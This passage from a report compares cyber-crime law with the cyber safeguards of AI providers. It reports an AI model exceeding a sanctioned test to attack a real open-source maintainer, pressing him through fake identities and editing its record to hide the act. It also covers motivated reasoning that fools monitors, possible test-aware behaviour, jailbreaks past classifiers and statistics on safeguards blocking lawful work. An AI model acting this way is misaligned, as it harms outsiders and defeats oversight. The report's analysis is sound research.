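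When someone uses an AI coding assistant to write attack code, Article 6 mainly concerns the user, who has produced or procured the program. Selling access to a general assistant should fall outside the article because the assistant is not designed primarily for crime. However, the article could cover a model that someone retrains to write malware and advertises to criminals.

Companies can be liable under the convention, unlike at the ICC. Article 12 covers offences that a senior person commits for the company's benefit, and offences by people under the company's authority that poor supervision made possible. The liability may be criminal, civil or administrative. A customer who misuses a product is not normally under the company's authority and does not act for its benefit, so this article does not make a provider liable for what its users do.

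A country can also decline to apply most of Article 6, but it must still criminalise distributing passwords and access codes for criminal use.

### The newer UN treaty

Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime closely follows Article 6. The text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) keeps both conditions, the exception for authorised testing and the right to opt out. It adds "obtaining" to the list of acts, which makes it clearer that someone who gets malware from another person, or from an assistant, can be guilty.

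CyberScoop has published criticism that the treaty's ban on hindering computers could expose security testers to prosecution. This fear seems overstated for commissioned tests, since the ban applies only to acts "without right". But the treaty does not define that phrase, and researchers who probe systems without an invitation have good reason to worry.

The treaty is not yet close to taking effect. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it needs 40 parties, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, lists ratifications by only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Counting signatures the database had added by 29 September 2026, the treaty had 95 signatories, including the European Union but not the United States.

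Azerbaijan has narrowed the tool offence. It will treat minor cases as lesser violations and impose criminal liability only if serious harm results, so an unused program would rarely lead to a conviction there. This does not affect the password provisions.

### Three national laws

British, American and German law all reach people who supply attack code, but they set different conditions:

| | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
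|---|---|---|---|
| Main provision | Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | 18 U.S.C. 1030, with the rules on attempt, conspiracy and aiding | Criminal Code, section 202c |
| Is making a hacking program a separate offence? | Yes | Not under section 1030 | Yes |
| Must the program itself have a criminal purpose? | No | No | Yes |
| What must a supplier think? | That criminal use is likely | That they are helping a crime, and they must intend to | That criminal use may follow, and they accept it |

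The British offence is the widest of the three. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers making or supplying "any article" intending that someone will use it in a computer crime. It also covers supplying an article while "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The article can be a dual-use program, so whether supplying it is an offence depends mostly on what the supplier believes. The section has no separate exception for testing, but testing a system with its owner's permission is not a computer crime.

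"Likely" is hard to define for a product with millions of users. A provider may be certain that somebody will misuse its assistant and still think misuse unlikely in any particular conversation. If a court looked at each supply separately, that provider would be safe from liability until someone there learned more about a particular user.

A more serious British offence, in section 3ZA of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, applies to people who knowingly carry out an unauthorised act that causes serious damage, or a significant risk of it, and who intend that damage or are reckless about it. Disrupting health services or supplies of water, energy or money counts. The maximum sentence is 14 years, according to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, an online collection of cyber laws. It rises to life if the act causes or seriously risks death, illness, injury or serious damage to national security.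 Because section 3A refers to section 3ZA, someone who writes the malware for such an attack can be guilty under section 3A before anyone launches it.

American law focuses on the attack. Section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Protected computers include almost any machine connected to interstate or foreign commerce, even some outside the United States.

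A first offence of this kind normally carries up to one year in prison, but the maximum rises to ten years if the attack impairs, or could impair, even one person's diagnosis, treatment or care. Locking an eye clinic's appointment system for a morning could meet that test. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a patient became worse, which was the difficulty in the Düsseldorf hospital case. To seek a life sentence, they would still have to prove that the attacker knowingly or recklessly caused a death.

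Section 1030 bans trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, but it has no general offence of writing malware. Prosecutors must connect the author to an attack, an attempt or a conspiracy. Aiding and abetting requires, among other things, that the helper acted before the crime was complete and "with the knowledge and intention of helping" someone commit it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's plea agreement with David Bukoski. Separate laws cover some tools. Marcus Hutchins, who created the Kronos banking malware, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to advertising a device for intercepting communications (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019).

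Victims of a hack can also sue the person who violated section 1030, but they can't use the statute to sue over negligent software design. A hospital would therefore struggle to use it against an AI provider whose safeguards were merely careless, though other laws might still apply.

### The German ruling on dual-use tools

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or passing on programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. When Germany introduced it in 2007, security professionals feared that it would criminalise their work. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, argued that a program has no single purpose because its purpose depends on the situation in which it is used.

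A manager at a security-testing company, a Berlin computer science professor and a Linux user took complaints to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court refused to hear the complaints because the law did not cover what the three were doing.

Under this reasoning, the offence covers a program only if its developer, or someone who modified it, intended it for crime and that intention is outwardly visible. The intention may show in the program's design or in marketing plainly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, even especially suitable, is not enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the offence.

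The professor gave students network-scanning tools and knew that a few had misused them. He told them to stop and went on teaching. The court found no risk of prosecution, because nothing suggested that the tools' developers had criminal aims. The finding helps anyone who supplies general-purpose software, but it depends on the nature of the tools and does not settle how much a supplier may know about misuse without becoming criminally liable.

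The security manager's case was harder because his company also collected real malware from dubious forums. The court relied on his state of mind. Most legal scholars thought that expecting and accepting criminal use was enough for guilt, which is a lower standard than the direct intent described in the Budapest commentary. Even so, the manager was preparing tests that the systems' owners had ordered. Such tests are not crimes, so he could lawfully obtain malware for them even if other visitors to the same forum had criminal plans.

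### How prosecutors proved one author's intent

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, and said he had meant it for legitimate administrators. He also cancelled the licences of customers who boasted about illegal use, according to a Daily Beast article discussed by Krebs on Security (2017). His defence was somewhat plausible because companies sell similar programs openly.

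The surrounding facts were much worse for Huddleston. He sold NanoCore on a forum full of inexperienced hackers, and prosecutors cited group chat logs. He also ran Net Seal, a licensing system that another programmer, Zachary Shames, used to distribute a program that recorded victims' keystrokes. According to the indictment, Shames paid Huddleston at least a thousand times. About 3,000 people received Shames's program and used it against 16,000 computers.

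Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, did not read the complaint as a claim that selling such tools is illegal in itself. He thought the case would depend on who knew what and when.

Huddleston pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what he intended. In his plea, quoted by Krebs on Security (2018), he admitted acting "with the purpose of furthering these unauthorized computer intrusions". A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison for aiding and abetting computer intrusions (U.S. Department of Justice, *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*, 2018). Because he admitted his intent, the case does not show how much weight a court would have given to the forum or the payments alone.

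When someone uses an AI assistant to write the program, some of this evidence may be in the conversation. If the user explains whose computers the program is for and why the owners must not notice it, they have written down much of what prosecutors had to piece together in Huddleston's case.

### When a company knows only that misuse happens

In 2017, an ISIS gunman attacked a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter and other platforms for aiding and abetting terrorism, arguing that the companies knew ISIS used their services and did too little to stop it. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, an appeals court let the case proceed on the basis of this "generalized knowledge".

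The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *US Supreme Court Decision Alert* (2023). According to the law firm Akerman, the appeals court had considered the platforms' general value to ISIS when it should have asked whether the companies consciously took part in the nightclub attack.

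Tomaszewski, writing for the Charity & Security Network, notes the court's observation that judges often accept weaker proof of knowledge when the proof of assistance is strong, and vice versa. An assistant that writes a working program for one user's attack gives more specific help than a website that carries a group's posts, so a court might demand less proof of the AI provider's knowledge, though it would still need some. The provider's position would be much like Twitter's if it knew only that a few of its customers were criminals, but not if its staff knew of a particular customer's plan.

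*Taamneh* was a civil case about an American anti-terrorism statute and did not involve AI. It would not protect a supplier in Britain who believed that a particular customer was likely to commit a computer crime.

### Lower thresholds than in war

The table compares how the two bodies of law treat acts against a civilian pension agency. The middle column covers acts during a war, and the last column covers acts in peacetime without the agency's permission.

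| Conduct | Is it an attack under IHL? | Is it an ordinary crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Write data-wiping malware and never use it | No | Often, if the author intends a crime |
| Break in and copy the records | No | Yes |
| Delete the records, with no physical damage | Governments disagree | Yes, though some countries require serious harm |
| Block the website with traffic for an afternoon | No for most governments, yes for Costa Rica | Yes, if national law treats the disruption as serious |
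| Burn out the servers | Yes | Yes |

Criminal law requires much less harm than IHL and can apply earlier, but it usually requires more proof of the person's state of mind. An army can breach IHL by failing to check its target, even if nobody meant to hurt civilians. But a programmer whose test malware escapes through carelessness has probably not committed any of the tool offences, because those require intent or at least a belief about criminal use. Someone who has already broken in has less protection, because under section 1030 an intruder who causes damage and loss commits a further offence even without intent or recklessness.

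## What do AI providers refuse today?

Criminal liability usually depends on what the programmer intended and whether the target's owner gave permission. An AI provider can rarely determine either from a prompt, so its rules depend mostly on what kind of help the user wants and, for riskier work, on who the user is.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists hacking techniques and sorts them by risk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines a wrongful act in its policy, much as a criminal statute does. Both companies refuse some lawful requests from ordinary users and refuse fewer from users they have vetted.

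### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Users generally have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

Fable's most visible safeguard is its classifiers, separate AI systems that read a conversation and block what they judge dangerous. In mid-2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber work that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart:

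| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, data wipers and denial of service; sabotage of power, water, transport or medical devices; writing or debugging malware; moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; security assessments of industrial control systems, core telecom networks or payment systems | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
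| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to an intrusion, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic believes the prohibited techniques are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evading antivirus software, but blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

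Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, do the high-risk work every day. Anthropic says that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation, separates a legitimate test from a harmful one. A criminal court would apply a similar standard. But Fable's classifiers are meant to block both hired testers and intruders, because Anthropic does not yet have good enough controls to let only the testers through.

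How providers treat requests involving vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, depends on how much the model adds to what people can already do. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss. If many models can find a flaw, the company would rather let Fable find and fix it too. The law has no such test. When a competitor releases a better model, Anthropic may start allowing a request it used to block, even if the target and likely harm are the same.

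Some crimes, such as ordinary fraud and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, fall outside all four categories, so the cyber classifiers do not cover them. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics.

### The safety margin

A classifier that blocked only obviously dangerous requests would miss many disguised ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers also block, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past a safeguard, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

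The margin causes false positives, meaning blocks on legitimate work. A developer who asks why a program crashes when it reads a long file may be fixing a bug, but the question can look like the first step towards an exploit. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model and expected the extra blocks to frustrate users.

Anthropic then made its classifiers even stricter after researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described the behaviour as routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the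 reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

When classifiers block a request to Fable, on most interfaces a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, with its own safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 concludes that this makes Fable's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. For these requests, the classifiers mainly withhold the stronger model's skill.

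### What changed in later models

With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic kept the four categories but changed one boundary. It now lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers.

The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not, so having it is a rough substitute for proof of permission. This substitute is weak for open-source software, because anyone can download the code, including someone planning to attack the organisations that run the software.

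The company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The company still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than its Opus 5 model has. A simple detector first uses the model's internal activity to flag traffic that seems related to hacking, and a second AI model then examines that traffic more closely. The final decision combines both results.

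Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2's classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit writing, but in early testing they blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1's did. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that now get through are probably harmless.

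### Three tiers for verified users

People whose work Fable blocks can apply to Anthropic's trusted-access scheme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October. The help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out what each one covers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
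| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Some activity is off limits in every tier. Anthropic bars even verified customers from destroying data or equipment on a large scale, launching denial-of-service attacks, causing physical damage, extorting money or interfering in elections. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious purpose.

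That list is shorter than Fable's prohibited category. It omits malware and antivirus evasion, and Red Team Access explicitly covers "offensive tool development". A verified tester can therefore probably get help with some things that are prohibited for everyone on Fable, although the page doesn't specify which.

The ban on physical damage excludes some lawful work, such as a destructive test ordered by the owner of a decommissioned data centre.

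Anthropic handles authorisation mainly by limiting whose systems a customer may work on. By default, the programme covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, where permission is easy to presume, and independent bug hunting under a company's bug bounty rules. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model on client work. An in-house testing team that wants Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

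That confirmation is a promise, and Anthropic does not describe checking the paperwork for each test. A dishonest employee at a verified company could still use the model to attack someone else's server. To help catch such misuse, Anthropic generally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data.

The company also offers a form of access that relies less on trusting the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting users prompt the model directly. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns findings and suggested fixes. Because customers cannot ask Mythos for an exploit, companies outside the verification programme can use the product.

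### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy bans using its services to facilitate the compromise of "the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". The ban covers dual-use activities if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond the authorisation given.

The three properties largely match the offences in Articles 2 to 5 of the Budapest Convention. Deleting a pension agency's records compromises their integrity, copying them compromises confidentiality, and flooding the agency's website with traffic compromises availability.

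For dual-use work, any one of the three faults is enough:

- A tester with a valid contract who plans to sell the client's passwords has malicious intent.
- A well-meaning researcher who breaks into a stranger's server has no authorisation.
- A tester hired to examine one server who moves on to the next has exceeded it.

The wording is slightly awkward because a successful penetration test also compromises a system's confidentiality, and the sentence has no explicit exception for tests the owner has permitted. OpenAI presumably allows them, since it sells tools for authorised security assessments.

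The policy covers what users may do but not which prompts the models decline. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) is more specific about refusals. In February, the company said it trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. It prohibited data exfiltration, creating or deploying malware, and "destructive or unauthorized testing". Because destructive testing is listed separately from unauthorized testing, the owner of the decommissioned data centre would probably not get help from OpenAI either.

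OpenAI now runs its trusted access under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, reviewing code and checking that patches work. Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals cannot apply for it.

The tier also determines which models refuse less. Blue users get fewer refusals from several older models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval as well as Red.

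Approved customers must turn Daybreak on before it takes effect, and OpenAI does not let them share access with their own clients. They may use it only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Like Anthropic, OpenAI relies on checking customers and on their promise to stay within those limits.

### How the rules compare with the law

Neither Anthropic's categories nor OpenAI's test contains any condition about armed conflict, military objectives or proportionality. The table compares the treatment of ordinary Fable users with the two bodies of law.

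| Request | IHL, during a war | Criminal law, in peacetime | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a civilian pension agency's records | Governments disagree about whether it is an attack | A crime without permission | Blocked |
| Flood a propaganda website with traffic | Not an attack for most governments | A crime if serious and without permission | Blocked |
| Disable an enemy radar | Lawful if the attacker follows the targeting rules | A crime | Blocked |
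| Alter the infusion pumps on a hospital ward | Unlawful | A crime without permission | Blocked |
| Break into your own company's network to test it | Not restricted | Lawful | Blocked |
| Search for flaws in the source code of a program that runs an enemy radar | Can make a civilian a lawful target | Usually lawful | Allowed since Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's outright ban on sabotaging data and on denial of service is much stricter than the restrictive reading of international humanitarian law, under which neither is an attack unless it is expected to cause injury or physical damage. The ban is also stricter than the expansive reading, because classifying an operation as an attack only makes it subject to the rules on targeting, and an army that follows those rules may still wipe an enemy's missile inventory records. Fable's classifiers should block the wiping malware regardless of who owns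 the records.

The ban is closer to ordinary criminal law, but it goes further than that too. A website's owner can lawfully ask a tester to flood it with traffic to see how much it can handle. If Anthropic counts an agreed stress test as a denial-of-service attack, even a verified tester will get no help with one. Whether making a hacking tool is an offence also depends on the maker's state of mind, whereas the classifiers are meant to block malware whatever the user intends.

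Both companies' emphasis on authorisation works well for peacetime hacking but badly for war, because an army attacking an enemy's radar won't have the enemy's consent. A soldier might argue that a government order counts as "proper authorization" under OpenAI's policy. That argument fails for Daybreak, because the enemy hasn't given permission to test its systems. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also warned of a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

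Among these rules, Anthropic's comparison of what a technique offers attackers and defenders comes closest to the proportionality test in international humanitarian law (IHL). Anthropic makes this comparison in advance for everyone who might use the technique, whereas IHL requires a commander to judge each attack separately. Ransomware fails Anthropic's comparison regardless of the circumstances, but a commander could reach different conclusions about two attacks that use the same ransomware.

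Approaches to hospitals also differ. Anthropic names medical devices among the physical systems that users may not sabotage, but it does not name hospitals or patient records. The omission matters little for an ordinary Fable user, because the ban on ransomware applies whether or not the victim is a hospital.

The omission could matter more for verified users. Anthropic lists industrial control systems, telecom networks and financial infrastructure as sensitive subjects for a security assessment, and gives power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers as examples for Specialized Access. A hospital's record system is on neither list, so a verified team could presumably test one under Red Team Access, like any other company's network. The examples suggest Anthropic is most concerned about failures that would spread across an economy, whereas IHL protects even a small clinic because of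 the patients inside. Since a hospital may lawfully hire people to test its own computers, the gap is dangerous mainly if a tester lies about having been hired.

The last row of the table shows a request that Fable now allows but that has serious consequences under IHL. The Tallinn experts thought that a civilian who looks for particular vulnerabilities in a targeted military system is clearly taking a direct part in hostilities. If the radar runs on open-source software, that civilian can ask Fable to check the code for flaws, and the request may look exactly like one from a volunteer who maintains the code.

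## How reliably do models tell lawful from unlawful requests?

Even when a provider writes a good refusal rule, its model may apply the rule badly, either helping with something unlawful or refusing something lawful. A model that works alone for hours may also do something unlawful during a lawful task. Researchers have studied each of these failures separately and with different models, so the results cannot be combined into a single accuracy figure.

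### When only the stated purpose changes

In 2025, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado tested eight models on prompts that openly violate IHL. Providers have since replaced those models, so the study is mostly of historical interest. The prompts were also easy cases. A request for malware to shut down the ventilators in a civilian hospital includes both the target and the intended harm, so a model needs to know almost no law to refuse it. People who know they are breaking the law have little reason to write such prompts. A request for the substation script described earlier would be a harder test.

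In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) at Irregular, an AI security company, wrote two prompts that differ only in their introductions, which state different purposes. Both ask a model to find files in a cloud account that seem to contain passwords, download them and clear the activity logs. Three frontier models refused one prompt and complied with the other.

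The models' behaviour has some legal logic, since criminal law also treats the same act differently depending on its purpose. That is why the German security manager could lawfully collect malware for tests his clients had ordered. But a court can check a defendant's account against contracts, payments and chat logs, while these models had only the user's own words. The cybersecurity experts who assessed the request thought legitimate users would seldom make it, though similar actions might come up in an audit or after an intrusion.

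Linder and colleagues conclude that refusal decisions should depend on a request's technical content, which they rate on five properties, rather than on its stated purpose. Their example is a single pair of prompts, which proves that the inconsistency exists but not how common it is.

Judging the content of each request separately can miss a serious attack made up of requests that each look harmless, as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025 showed.

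### Lawful coding tasks that safeguards stopped

The best recent figures on false alarms come from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well coding agents work when an organisation restricts their network access and privileges. The researchers tested 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 801 trials per model. The researchers also recorded every time a provider's own safeguards intervened.

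The safeguards flagged 98 trials and ended 73 of them. All 98 involved five models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | Trials flagged, out of 801 | Trials ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 |

Only 16 of the 89 tasks had flagged trials, and four of those tasks accounted for almost half of the flags. The task called "vulnerable-secret" had the most, with 18, and set off both companies' safeguards. A protein-design task had 12, and only Anthropic's models refused it. The other two tasks, getting JavaScript past a web filter and breaking an old cipher, had nine each.

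All of this work was lawful because the agents were solving exercises inside containers built for that purpose, so every flag was legally a false alarm. Some flags may still have been correct under the providers' rules, which deliberately exclude some lawful work. The researchers had not enrolled in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, so their results show what an unverified customer would get.

OpenAI's safeguards were also inconsistent, stopping some attempts at a task while letting identical attempts proceed. In 25 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 43 flagged trials, the session resumed and the agent finished its run.

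The table omits the requests that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, so it makes Fable look less restricted than it was. Opus 4.8 answered at least one request in 27.6% of Fable's trials and every request in 12.9%. A customer who counted only refusals would miss most of these interventions.

In the trials without added restrictions, safeguards caused only 1.3% of the five models' attempts to fail, and no model's success rate fell by more than 2.2 percentage points. A security team would probably see more failures, because so many of the flags were on security tasks. Anthropic has since changed Fable's classifiers, so the figures for Fable 5 may no longer be accurate. The benchmark contains no unlawful tasks, so the study could not measure how many harmful requests the same safeguards would have let through.

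### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could hack into a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of those runs and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

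In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project unrelated to the test. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly questioned the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

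Everyone involved in the test had permission to attack the simulated network but not the project. A human tester who attacked the project would have exceeded their authorisation, which OpenAI's policy bans, and would probably have committed a crime.

In this unusual setup, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers, so the models were running without their outer safeguards. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. This mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents also attacked outsiders in some runs with correct instructions.

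### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had failed to realise that the maintainer was a real person. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the malicious submission and made versions with as many as 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. With each version, they let the model continue the task in a simulation and separately asked it about the target.

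After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

Sixteen facts from which the model could have worked out that it should stop had no visible effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. That is still a worrying number for a direct instruction, but the difference matters for anyone writing a refusal rule.

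Other models shared Mythos 5's gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

Recognising harm and refraining from it are different abilities, so a test that asks a model whether a request is harmful does not show what the model will do halfway through a difficult task. Most exams of legal knowledge, for people or machines, test only recognition.

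Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, along with a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task.

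The bias makes misconduct harder to detect because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the claim that nobody real is involved. In a criminal case, a human tester who honestly believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise might lack criminal intent, but a jury would be unlikely to accept that defense from someone who had just told a colleague that the maintainer was real.

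### The same test in 100 scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them. They measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reasons it gave when it stopped short:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
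| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful.

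The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models raised the possibility of a conduct test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs, and they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

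All eight models ran without cyber classifiers, and all the scenarios were hacking exercises. A model may behave differently when a user asks it to write a single program than when it already has a simulated target to break into. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

### What criminals and spies did with Claude

Tests cannot show how people misuse models in practice. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

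Some of the targets provide essential services. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two computer science undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, including some in healthcare and energy. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters attacked an energy company and claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

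Most of the harm in the cyber case studies came from stealing data, and none of them describes anyone shutting down a hospital. Stealing data is a crime almost everywhere, but it is not an attack under any of the government definitions compared earlier. A model that refused only requests to help with attacks in the IHL sense would have assisted with nearly all of this harm.

Some of these operations would also have been hard to distinguish from legitimate work. The Chinese-speaking group looked for flaws in a security product and confirmed them in its own lab, as an honest researcher would. One extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into. The same technique used against the same company could have been lawful or criminal, depending on whether the company had authorised it at the time.

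Claude did refuse some requests, including one in a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases to report, and did not compare them with the number of similar requests its models refused. The cases prove that Claude has helped with serious crimes, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

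### What these studies do not measure

None of these studies tests models on the legal questions that divide governments, such as whether crashing a server for ten minutes is an attack or whether an army may delete a pension database. Grading the answers would be awkward because lawyers disagree, but it would be possible. A researcher could have a model classify the same power cut under Israel's published position and then under France's, since each gives a fairly definite result. The researcher could also leave the position unspecified and check whether the model's answer describes the law as unsettled.

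*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) proposes a benchmark for how well models comply with the law. It would also test whether a model's compliance depends on the situation, because a model might learn to appear law-abiding under evaluation and behave differently once oversight weakens. AISI had difficulty interpreting the newer Claude models' low scores, which is a good reason to include such a test.

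Most lawful hacking depends on authorisation, but none of these studies measures whether a model can tell genuine permission from forged permission. This needs a separate test, because even a model with extensive legal knowledge may be unable to tell the difference from a chat alone.

The studies cited here also don't measure how often a public model, with all its safeguards on, helps with an unlawful cyber operation. AISI switched the classifiers off, and Davidovich and colleagues used only lawful tasks. To measure the rate in real use, a provider would have to review a random sample of conversations. Even then, the reviewers would often lack the facts that decide whether a request was lawful, such as who owned the target.

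## What if the user is a state or fights for one?

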